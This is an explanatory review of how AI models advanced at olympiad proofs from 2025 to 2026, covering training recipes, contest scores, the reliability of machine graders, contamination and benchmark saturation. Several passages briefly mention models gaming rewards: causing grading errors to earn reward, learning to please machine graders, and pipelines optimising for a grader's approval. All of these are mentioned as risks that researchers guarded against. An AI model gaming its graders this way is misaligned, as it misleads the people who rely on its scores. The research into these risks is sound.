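In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on olympiad proofs that experts had marked. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76.6% and 87.7%. The earlier test used different data, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap in scores.

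Small models were at most about 10% behind the large ones on this measure, mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They were also much less likely to give the same verdict three times. Naik and colleagues describe two typical mistakes. A model may copy the faulty step into its own reasoning and accept it, or it may supply a missing argument itself and fail to count the gap against the proof.

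One of the best remedies exploits the second mistake by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining this kind of specialised prompt with general ones in 12 calls raised one 35-billion-parameter model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset. But a strict step-by-step prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began rejecting correct proofs.

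### Gold-level scores from a small model

In May 2026, Li, Zhan and colleagues presented SU-01 in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. They reported its scores after every stage of training, which makes the paper unusually useful for working out what caused the improvement.

The proof scores below come from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, half basic and half advanced. The final-answer scores come from a companion test of similar difficulty.

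| Stage | Final answers | Proofs, basic | Proofs, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation of worked proofs | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| Draft-check-revise loop | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

The starting model fit the early 2025 pattern of strong answers and poor proofs. The imitation stage trained it on 338,000 examples from a DeepSeek model, including critiques and repairs. This improved its proofs but made its final answers worse.

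The next stage rewarded only correct final answers, yet the proof scores rose by 19 points on the basic half and 10 on the advanced half. Petrov, Mahdavi and their colleagues had suspected that such rewards encouraged bluffing. These results suggest that the harm depends on what the model has already learned, since SU-01 could write out and check its arguments before this stage began.

The next stage of training rewarded whole proofs, which improved results almost exclusively on the advanced problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 judged the proofs. Li and colleagues gave the model failed proofs to repair and reused rare successes on hard problems for further training. They also removed malformed responses before judging so that the model couldn't earn rewards by causing grading errors.

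On IMO 2025, SU-01 scored 21 points when answering directly and 35 with a loop based on Huang and Yang's. Problems 1 and 3 each rose from 1 point to 7, accounting for 12 of the 14 extra points. Problems 4 and 5 each rose from 6 to 7, and Problem 6 stayed at zero. The comparison isn't perfect because an automatic grader marked the direct answers, while human experts marked those produced with the loop.

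SU-01's score on the 2026 USAMO also rose from 15 to 35, equal to the top score among 340 human contestants. This took considerable extra computing, with a typical first draft running to 106,000 tokens, a revision to 83,000 and a check to 28,700.

Its attempt at IMO 2025 Problem 6 failed because it assumed the grid's columns could be rearranged freely. Rearranging them can move all the gaps onto the diagonal, but it can also split a rectangular tile into separate pieces. The worthless proof that NVIDIA's models judged perfect 24 times also relied on an invalid rearrangement of columns.

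### Dividing the credit

An even smaller model makes it possible to compare the effect of training with the effect of size. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs and then used reinforcement learning. The reward came from a 20-billion-parameter model, which graded proofs using a seven-point marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem. The table also includes ProofBench, a separate test from IMO-ProofBench.

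| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| 4 billion, after imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| 4 billion, with a scaffold | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 685 billion parameters | 57.9% | 60.6% |

Making the general-purpose model almost 60 times as large raised its score by about 14 points on each test. Proof training raised the small model's score by 20 points on one test and 25 on the other. The scaffold added another 17 or 18 points but used about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

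Gemini 3 Pro marked these proofs, and a model trained on machine marks might learn to score well with machine graders without getting better at mathematics. A human evaluator on the team checked a sample and found no clear sign of this. The human and Gemini marks agreed on most problems, and Gemini gave only one proof, of IMO 2025 Problem 2, a much higher mark than it deserved.

Proof training contributed more than the scaffold for both small models. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, training raised SU-01's score by 32 points, from 6.2% to 38.1%, and the scaffold added another 11. Imitation accounted for a large share of QED-Nano's gain, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives further evidence of its value. When NVIDIA's researchers needed a mathematics teacher for later versions of that 30-billion-parameter model, they chose the version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

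However, the small models imitated proofs written by larger DeepSeek models, so part of the gain listed under "training" in these tables comes from ability the larger models already had. Qu and colleagues showed that a 4-billion-parameter model can hold a good deal of that ability, but not that it could have acquired it without a strong teacher model.

The balance is different for large models. The scaffold raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the IMC from 57.7% to 94.5% without extra training. Moshkov and colleagues tested their three models on 30 problems worth 210 points, first separately and then together.

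| Model | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Including best unaccepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Nemotron 3 Ultra | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Supervised specialist | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three | 91 | 167 | 188 |

Eight rounds of checking and revising raised the original model's accepted total from 34 to 145. Specialist training made a big difference in the first round but added only 3 to 18 points to the final total. In the single-model runs, each model judged its own proofs, so some of the first-round difference may come from how strictly it judged them.

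More attempts from the same model helped very little. Doubling the reinforcement-learning specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score of its top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. Spending about the same number of extra tokens on 64 attempts by the supervised specialist instead raised the score to 159, because that model could solve problems the other couldn't.

Revision also turned some bad proofs into good ones. The team tried to save computing by discarding weak first drafts after three quick judgments. In 44% of the problems they examined, this would have discarded the draft that led to the accepted proof.

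The causes depend on one another, so they can't each be given a fixed percentage of the credit. Qu and colleagues trained one version of their model by standard reinforcement learning and another with a simple scaffold. The two did about equally well in a single attempt, but the second gained much more from using that scaffold after training. The underlying model also limits how much a scaffold can help. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, changing the scaffold added 2.0 to 11.3 points on IMO 2026 for the models that had room to improve, but it didn't enable any of the weaker ones to solve Problem 3.

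A model probably needs enough ability, from size, training or both, to find the main idea of a proof at least occasionally. Checking and revising can then turn occasional success into a reliable score. This also explains how public models could fail to reach bronze in July 2025 while one of them, with the right scaffold, apparently solved five problems within days.

### What closed laboratories haven't published

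OpenAI and Google may have used similar methods, but neither has said whether a trained verifier supplied the reward, how many proofs people graded, or how much of the result came from searching during the test. Qu and colleagues describe the training behind the proprietary systems as largely undisclosed.

The published recipes are closely related, so their agreement can't settle whether gold-level scores require this approach. QED-Nano imitates DeepSeekMath-V2, SU-01 used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a judge, and NVIDIA borrowed its reward design and search method. The recipes do show that the approach is sufficient for those scores. A laboratory with a much stronger base model might need less proof training or an entirely different reward.

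Even DeepSeek's work is hard for outsiders to repeat because, as Qu and colleagues note, the company didn't release its training data and relied on human judgments at several stages. NVIDIA released its data, code and trained models, so its 30-point result is the easiest of the official gold-level results to investigate. Doing so would still take a lot of hardware, since the contest run alone used about 4,800 GPU-hours.

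## Late 2025 to 2026: near-perfect scores and how far to trust them

From late 2025, the best models did well even on contests that were only days old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on the 2026 USAMO, and in July 2026 two Chinese companies announced full marks at the IMO. The Putnam and USAMO scores below come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team's account of its recent tests, and the IMO scores come from the companies that entered.

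| Contest | System | Marked by | Score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a scaffold | Official jury | 86% | Would rank in the top three |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Three models, then people | 95% | Best contestant: 83% |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Three models, then people | 98% | Best contestant: 83% |
| IMO, July 2026 | Huawei's Celia | IMO graders, according to press reports | 100% | Seven contestants also got 100% |
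| IMO, July 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | IMO graders, according to the company | 100% | Seven contestants also got 100% |
| IMO, July 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron | IMO graders | 71% | One point above the gold cutoff |

### Official marks at two university contests

The Putnam's organisers let MathArena enter six complete sets of solutions, which the official jury marked knowing that models had written them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in the scaffold from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86%, or about 103 points out of 120. This is the only Putnam score in the team's main findings, so it is probably the best of the six and may overstate how well a typical entry did.

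DeepSeekMath-V2 itself had scored 118 on the 2024 Putnam, but that exam was almost a year old and DeepSeek arranged the marking, so there are more reasons to doubt that score than the lower one. The 15-point gap doesn't measure contamination, because the two runs used different models and different problems.

Lean provers from ByteDance and Harmonic also did well on the 2025 paper, which a generous jury can't explain.

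In November 2025, the organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian contest with ten problems, accepted one set of solutions without telling the jury that a model was involved. Blind marking is the better design because a juror who knows that a machine wrote a proof might look harder for errors or give fluent writing too much credit. Unfortunately, MathArena's main findings don't include a Schweitzer score.

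### The 2026 USAMO

A year earlier, Petrov and colleagues had found that no model available at the time of the USAMO scored above 5%. The table shows how seven models did on the 2026 exam. All the percentages are consistent with whole marks averaged over four attempts, and the totals in the last column are calculated on that basis.

| Model | Score | Points (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 41.25 |
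| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 19.75 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 18.75 |

According to Li and colleagues, the best of the 340 human contestants scored 35, and the cutoff for gold was 25. Both OpenAI models therefore outscored every contestant, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored half a point above the cutoff.

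The proofs also varied in how easy they were to read. MathArena's judges consistently preferred GPT-5.4's, which made good use of lemmas and clear sections. They found that Qwen3.5's often left out important details, while GLM 5's buried the argument in long paragraphs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked a model to shorten correct solutions as much as possible without changing the argument, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Gaps are probably easier to miss in an overlong proof, so style can affect the marks even when a grader tries to judge only correctness.

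### Full marks at the IMO

By 22 July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, had each announced a perfect IMO score. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers received its answers for grading.

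Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. Two of them were on the American team, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

Xiaohongshu's model was still in beta. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that it was the lightest of three related models and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future". A release would let outsiders rerun the test, though by then the model might have trained on published solutions.

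None of these reports quotes the IMO confirming the scores, as its president did for Google's 35 points in 2025. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, states that the organisers marked both perfect papers, but names no source at the IMO.

There is good indirect evidence, however. The IMO's graders also marked NVIDIA's entry in 2026, so the IMO did run a marking process for AI systems that year. Moshkov and colleagues found these graders stricter than the team's own judges. It would also be foolish for a company to invent a score that the organisers could publicly deny.

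The two 42s are therefore probably real marks, but the conditions behind them are much less clear. The press reports don't cover how much computing power either company used, how many proofs its system wrote for each one it submitted, or how anyone enforced the ban on human help. In 2025 the IMO said it couldn't validate such things, and nothing in the reports suggests this had changed. Anyone who accepted the 2025 gold medals should probably accept these scores too, with the same reservations about comparing them to a student's.

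### Unofficial tests on the same problems

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. These were private tests, and the IMO had no part in them. Jurnalul says that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, and complains that much of the press treated the scores as equivalent to the official results.

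That claim about the marking needs some caution, because the newspaper attributes it only vaguely to analysts and confuses the dates of earlier IMO results. If the claim is right, a Claude-based grader gave full marks to a model from Claude's own developer. Either way, the reliability of Das's scores depends on how accurate his grader is.

SignalPilot Labs, which makes a scaffold called AutoFyn, published a more careful test in September 2026. AutoFyn works in rounds, and in each round separate agents plan, write and review. Each round starts the model afresh with only a written record of what has worked and failed so far, so that a long run doesn't fill the model's working memory.

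AutoFyn also tries to refute the proof by computer. It searches small or extreme cases for counterexamples to a claimed bound, and uses algebra software to check a claimed identity for discrepancies. For Problem 3, such a search could in principle find a stick for which the tempting but wrong strategy of halving the longest piece fails. *AutoFyn Technical Report* acknowledges that finding no counterexample does not show that a proof is correct.

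The report takes its IMO marks from a companion study, *Beyond the Model* (Hasan, Dutta and Moon, 2026). After each run, a leading model from a different system audited the proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. No marks went back to the system that wrote the proofs. The standard was stricter than the IMO's in one important way, since a proof that left an essential step unproved got zero. Totals such as 40 aren't multiples of seven, so the auditors must also have deducted a point or two for lesser faults.

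The table compares each model's scores in its developer's coding agent and in AutoFyn. The scores for the last three models are averages of three runs. The medals are based on the 2026 cutoffs of 29, 23 and 16.

| Model | Developer's agent | AutoFyn | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | gold in both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | gold in both |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | silver, then gold |
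| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | bronze, then gold |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | silver, then gold |

Claude Fable 5 was the only model to complete the paper in both agents. The three weaker models moved up to gold without any change to the models themselves, so readers can learn little about a model from a medal unless they know which scaffold it used.

None of those three models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, which limited them to a maximum score of 35. Opus 4.8 averaged 34.7 with AutoFyn, so it apparently solved the other five problems every time and lost a single point over three runs. AutoFyn made these models reliable on problems they were capable of solving, but it did not enable them to solve Problem 3. Like the unsolved tiling problem of 2025, Problem 3 is the kind of ad hoc problem that machines have done worst on.

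AutoFyn's makers ran the comparison themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the gains. They also admit that the agents differed in how long they ran, which tools they had and what they could look up, so the table can't show what caused the improvement. The scores for the top two models matter more here, since they suggest that Das's perfect scores for OpenAI and Anthropic were at least plausible. But the news reports don't say which specific models he used, and AutoFyn's results don't bear on the models from Axiom Math and Moonshot AI.

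Lean again avoids the problem of lenient grading. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents solved Axiom Math's formal versions of all six IMO problems, with no partial credit allowed. The same system solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench. If the formal statements are faithful, the IMO result is strong evidence that an AI system can write complete formal proofs for the whole paper. It is weaker evidence that the system could have found those proofs in July, because the study appeared in October, long after solutions were public.

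### How machine marks compare with human marks

Das's test apparently relied only on machine marking, and models also did the first marking of the USAMO and AutoFyn proofs. Such marks can be very wrong, since in 2025 machine graders inflated some USAMO totals about twentyfold.

For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena had a jury of three models grade the solutions, then had people review each one. The table converts the results to points out of 42.

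| Proofs by | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 40 | 40.25 | 40.25 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.25 | 31 | 31.25 | 33.75 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.75 | 19.5 | 19.75 | 24.75 | 27.75 |

The jury's scores were always within a quarter of a point of the final total, and GPT-5.4 alone was just as accurate. The other two judges scored too high. Gemini gave Claude's proofs 27.75 points, enough for gold, when they had earned 19.75. Favouritism doesn't explain this well, because Gemini overmarked Claude's proofs by 8 points and its own by less than 5.

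All three judges gave GPT-5.4's proofs nearly the right total, but agreement on near-perfect proofs is weak evidence that a judge can spot a flaw. A grader that awarded 7 points to every proof would have given them 42, only two points too high. The rows for Gemini and Claude are more informative.

The human column also has a problem, because the reviewers were checking marks the jury had already proposed and may have let some doubtful ones stand. This could make the jury look more accurate than it would if compared with people marking from scratch.

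In two studies, people marked the proofs without starting from a machine's marks. In one, by Naik and colleagues (April 2026), models only had to say whether each proof was correct, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. In the two collections marked out of 7, any proof that scored below 7 counted as incorrect.

An AI grader's verdicts depend heavily on its prompt, so its scores mean little unless the prompt is known. Two of the team's prompts for finding errors led the same model to opposite verdicts on 51% of the problems. The harshest prompt caught 108 of 140 known errors, but some of the prompts made models reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

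To see what such error rates do to a perfect score, take a lenient grader that accepts 99% of correct proofs and 24% of flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, about the same as the best in the study. If a system solves all six IMO problems, the grader gives it full marks with probability 0.99⁶, or 94%. If one of the six proofs is flawed, the probability is still

0.99⁵ × 0.24 ≈ 23%.

This grader is thus about four times as likely to give full marks to a submission with six correct proofs as to one with five. A perfect score is useful evidence that all six proofs are correct, but it is far from conclusive, especially in 2026, when the main question about a strong system was whether it had solved Problem 3.

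Any mistakes by the grader in Das's test are probably not independent, given what Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot among model judges. A grader that accepts a plausible but flawed argument from one model is likely to accept it from another, so the four perfect scores are probably much weaker evidence than they would be if the mistakes were independent.

The October 2026 study *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, mostly by researchers at Huawei, asked models to mark proofs out of 7. The team planted subtle errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. Each error was chosen to lose a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked each of the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions, and the team tested 20 models in several settings.

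The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large differences in marks more heavily than small ones. Kappa between the human experts was 0.76, higher than between any model and the human marks. A more elaborate method, in which a model argues for each possible mark and then repeatedly judges those arguments, raised kappa by 26.4% over an earlier machine grader, but still fell short of the agreement between human experts.

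Even the experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time. Their marks were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions and within two on 94%. The typical difference, measured as a root mean square, was 1.09 points. If such differences are independent from one problem to the next, two experts marking a six-problem paper would typically differ by about

1.09 × √6 ≈ 2.7 points.

This figure is a rough upper limit for official contests, where graders compare notes and most proofs are either nearly complete or nearly worthless. It is still larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and larger than the gap between NVIDIA's 30 points and the gold cutoff.

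MathArena described automated grading as accurate, while the October study found considerable room for improvement. Both can be right, because they tested different things. MathArena used several judges together to grade ordinary attempts, many of them clearly right or clearly wrong, whereas the October study deliberately filled its proofs with errors that are easy to miss. QEDBench, a study of university-level proofs, had also found models too lenient. Some evidence suggests that models tend to overlook errors in their own work, which *Not All Proofs Are Equal* gives as one reason for using problems with known answers.

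The best defence is probably to use more than one kind of marker. Leang and colleagues counted their own IMO 2026 solutions as complete only if Lean accepted the proof and a model then found that the formal version covered the whole written argument. OpenAI's Codex and a former IMO medallist also marked the solutions separately. Codex marked against reference solutions that included some by Kimi K3, another AI model, so the medallist's marks are more independent.

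The largest gains don't depend on machine grading. An official jury marked the Putnam paper, people reviewed the USAMO proofs, and the IMO had its own graders. Doubts about machine grading apply most to Das's four perfect scores, since a somewhat lenient grader could easily turn a 35 into a 42.

### Could the models have seen the solutions?

The Putnam result is the least likely to be affected by solutions in the training data, because MathArena ran systems that existed at the time of the contest. The USAMO result is slightly less clear. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card in April 2026, a month after the exam, so the model's training data might include solutions. But the older GPT-5.4 already scored 95%, and removing GPT-5.5 from the table would change very little.

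An agent that can search the web might also find solutions while it works, even if its model finished training before the contest. NVIDIA's system had no internet access. The press reports don't say whether Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's did, and the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, when online discussion could already have begun. The time limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

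Even so, contamination can't account for much of the rise. The models of early 2025 failed on IMO Shortlist problems whose solutions had been online for years, so access to old solutions was not enough. And systems that almost certainly hadn't seen the answers did well on the Putnam and, in NVIDIA's case, the IMO. Contamination could, however, explain a few points at the top, such as the difference between 95% and 98%, or one hard problem in a late rerun of the IMO.

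### What six problems can show

Six problems are too few to measure a high success rate. Suppose a system has the same chance of solving each problem on a paper, and successes are independent. The table gives its chance of a perfect score and the chance that at least one of ten such systems gets one.

| Chance per problem | Perfect paper | At least one perfect paper among ten systems |
|---|---|---|
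| 60% | 5% | 38% |
| 70% | 12% | 71% |
| 80% | 26% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | over 99% |

A single perfect paper is therefore compatible with any success rate from about 60% upwards. The last column matters because companies choose whether to publicise their scores. If ten companies entered with systems that solve four problems in five, at least one would very likely get full marks and could announce it, while the others could keep their scores private. The reports don't include the number of companies that entered in 2026.

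Real papers are less random than this, since Problems 1 and 4 are much easier than 3 and 6. A strong system's total depends mostly on one or two hard problems. The next paper will have different ones, so a perfect score is even weaker evidence of how the system will do on it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* says its proof contests can track overall progress but can't reliably rank models. On the USAMO, out of 168 marks over four attempts, GPT-5.5 lost 3 and GPT-5.4 lost 8, a difference that one flawed proof could explain.

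The rise since early 2025 is far too big to be luck. A system that solved 5% of problems would get a perfect six-problem paper once in 64 million tries. GPT-5.4 also kept up its score over four attempts, and the improvement shows on several contests with different problems and graders. Small samples do leave doubt about the order of the leading systems and whether any of them would get full marks again.

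### Comparing one year with another

The best IMO score by an AI system rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The even seven-point steps are partly an accident of the problems set each year, since systems with a wide range of abilities would all have scored 35 in 2025.

Human results provide a rough way to adjust for this. Roughly a twelfth of contestants win gold medals. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's systems scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, which put them near the bottom of that group. A system with full marks in 2026 tied with seven of the 666 students, in the top 1%. Perfect scores were about equally rare in 2025, when five students had them. On this measure, the best systems improved from the gold cutoff to the top 1% in a year.

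The adjustment isn't very precise, because the problems that are hard for students aren't always the ones that are hard for AI models. An exam could be unusually easy for models without this showing in the students' marks.

Running one fixed model on several years' papers would be better, but the older papers are contaminated and new ones arrive only once a year. Comparing models on a single paper avoids the problem. In AutoFyn's test on IMO 2026, two models solved Problem 3 while three others failed it 18 times, so the best models had an ability the others lacked, regardless of how hard the paper was compared with earlier years.

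Even a large difference in difficulty between the 2025 and 2026 papers would not explain most of the rise in USAMO scores. The 2026 paper wasn't easy, since no contestant scored above 35. Even if it had been easy enough to double a model's score, GPT-5.4's result would be equivalent to 20 points on a harder paper, ten times the best model's score at the time of the 2025 contest.

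## What benchmark designers expected and how they changed their tests

Most designers of proof benchmarks published a low score and an explanation of why the test was hard, but no estimate of how long it would stay hard. In the table, a test is nearly saturated once any AI system has scored at least 90% on it. An asterisk marks a test whose problems changed between launch and that score.

The last two rows list research-level tests. *First Proof Second Batch* by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) consists of unpublished problems from working mathematicians. ArXivLean, from *Beyond Benchmarks*, requires Lean proofs of results in new papers.

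| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Designers' view | First score of 90% or more | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F* | 2021 | 29% | A stepping stone to the IMO Grand Challenge | July 2025 | about 48 |
| PutnamBench* | July 2024 | 0.2% | Progress needs "significant breakthroughs" | December 2025 | 17 |
| USAMO, tested by MathArena* | March 2025 | under 5% | Current models are inadequate, and training methods may be too | March 2026 | 12 |
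| IMO, tested by MathArena* | July 2025 | 31% | "Significant room for improvement" | July 2026 | 12 |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | November 2025 | 89% | Meant for models at an early stage | November 2025 | under 1 |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | November 2025 | 66% | Even the strongest models have room for growth | February 2026 | 3 |
| First Proof, second batch* | June 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | No prediction | October 2026 | 4 |
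| ArXivLean | May 2026 | 17% | Extremely hard, but scores should rise | Not reached by May 2026 | – |

The lifetimes get shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend. The advanced half of IMO-ProofBench started at 66%, so models had much less room to improve on it than on PutnamBench. The USAMO and IMO are held once a year, so those rows can't show an interval shorter than 12 months. The IMO launch score also covers only public models, while unreleased models from OpenAI and Google scored 83% on the same exam.

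Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level test of final answers, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

### Who predicted a long life?

None of these designers predicted when models would overtake their tests. PutnamBench's makers came closest to predicting that theirs would last when they said progress would need breakthroughs. Petrov and colleagues similarly suggested that training methods like GRPO might be insufficient for rigorous proof. Both claims looked doubtful within about a year and a half.

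The others mostly described what they had measured. Balunovic and colleagues wrote of room for improvement at the IMO when the best public models were scoring just under 40%. They were right, so it would be unfair to count that as a failed forecast. ArXivLean went further and predicted that models would improve on the benchmark as Lean matured.

*Live lean triathlon*, a proposal posted on the Lean community's forum, calls its benchmark "inherently resilient against performance saturation" because testers can move on to harder, unproven statements when models improve. This may keep the collection useful for years, but models could still saturate any particular set of problems, and scores on next year's harder statements won't be directly comparable with this year's.

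### Apex and choosing problems that models fail

Designers have mostly judged difficulty by what people find hard. miniF2F and PutnamBench use contest problems, IMO-ProofBench sorts its problems by IMO difficulty, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* describes problems that often take expert mathematicians several hours. Designers can instead test problems on current models and keep the ones the models fail.

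In August 2025, MathArena built Apex, a final-answer benchmark, by running leading models on very hard problems from that year's major high-school competitions. The 12 problems that every tested model failed became Apex, and another 48 that at least one model failed became the Apex Shortlist. By May 2026, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

If a benchmark includes only problems that current models fail, those models will score zero at launch, whether the problems are just beyond their abilities or far beyond them. The score therefore doesn't indicate how much a model would need to improve to solve them.

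Some of the failures will also be bad luck. Suppose a model solves each of 100 candidate problems 15% of the time, and the designers try each problem four times. The chance of four failures is 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so roughly 52 problems would look impossible. If the designers ran the same model again on those 52, it would score about 15%. Bad luck can't explain a rise to 80%, but it means that a launch score of zero is too low even for the models used in the selection.

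In late April 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues had the problems' authors test them for First Proof's second batch on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that made it into the batch. About a month later, four AI systems solved seven of the ten between them.

No new generation of models had been released in that month. One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers hadn't been able to screen against because it wasn't available under their privacy terms. The others were scaffolds around public models that could run for up to 24 hours. Models of the same generation may therefore be able to solve a problem with more computation even if one of them failed it in a single short attempt.

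### IMO-ProofBench, a test built after the gold medal

By November 2025, when Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind published *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, it was widely known that models could reach gold at the IMO. The paper presents IMO-ProofBench, the 60-problem test later used for SU-01 and QED-Nano. The basic half ranges in difficulty from below IMO level to medium IMO level, and most of its problems are reworded versions of existing ones. The advanced half is equivalent to five complete IMO exams. IMO medallists wrote 18 of its 30 problems from scratch, six are altered IMO 2024 problems, and six come directly from the 2025 USAMO.

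Altering a problem is meant to stop a model from recognising it. In a companion set of final-answer problems, for example, the team took an algebra problem about positive numbers x, y and z and substituted x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a and z = c + a − b, where a, b and c are the side lengths of a triangle. The three expressions are positive exactly when such a triangle exists, so the mathematics is the same but the problem looks different. Every model scored lower on the companion set after the alterations.

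Experts marked the proofs out of 7. The later scores in this table come from *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which copied them from the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2026.

| System | Advanced half |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 35.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 61.9% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO gold version | 65.7% |
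| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 76.7% |
| Aletheia | 91.9% |

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent, announced in February 2026, that writes, checks and revises proofs. The basic half of the benchmark stayed difficult for an even shorter time, since DeepSeekMath-V2 came out in the same month as the benchmark and scored 99% on that half.

Google's model scored 65.7% at launch, against 23.3% for the best model from another company. That gap may overstate Google's lead, because Google had developed its model with this benchmark, and the team had compared human and machine grades on 170 internal systems. Repeated testing on the same 30 problems can favour systems that happen to suit them. Within weeks, DeepSeek scored 61.9%, nearly closing the gap.

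Huang and Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with their scaffold, but it scored only 24.8% here. Google ran its own implementation of the scaffold, which may have been weaker. The result also fits Epoch AI's view that the first five problems of that IMO were unusually accessible.

Later scaffolds did much better. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used ordinary Gemini models, and in expert grading its scaffold beat the gold-winning version of Deep Think and every other system except Aletheia. Experts graded only one full run for each of two models, and the paper warns that a pipeline can end up optimising for a machine grader's approval as it runs. The result is still good evidence that a system can beat a test without specialised training.

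### Why the tests didn't last

There are at least five plausible explanations, and they overlap. I think the change in methods matters most because it best explains the sudden rise in 2025, but it doesn't explain everything.

#### Human effort as a measure of difficulty

People's difficulty ratings are more accurate than their reputation suggests, and they put 2025 contest problems in roughly the right order of difficulty for AI models. On Epoch AI's ten-point scale, several public models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5, GPT-5 scored 69% at level 6, and no model solved a problem at level 9.

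There are exceptions. In 2024, for example, AlphaProof took similar amounts of time on easy and hard algebra problems. Another exception is Kangaroo, a contest for middle-school students. Balunovic and colleagues originally left it out because models had already saturated it. MathArena later included it with each problem as an image, and GPT-5.5 scored 95%, slightly below its 97% on the much harder AIME.

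Designers can't use the ratings to predict how quickly models will improve. Models might need one year or ten to get from level 7 to level 9, and a designer who bases the estimate on how long a student would need is likely to guess too many.

#### Models that had never trained on proofs

The early scores on the USAMO and PutnamBench came mostly from models that hadn't been trained specifically for proofs or Lean, so they were little guide to what such training could achieve. Specialised training later roughly doubled QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench.

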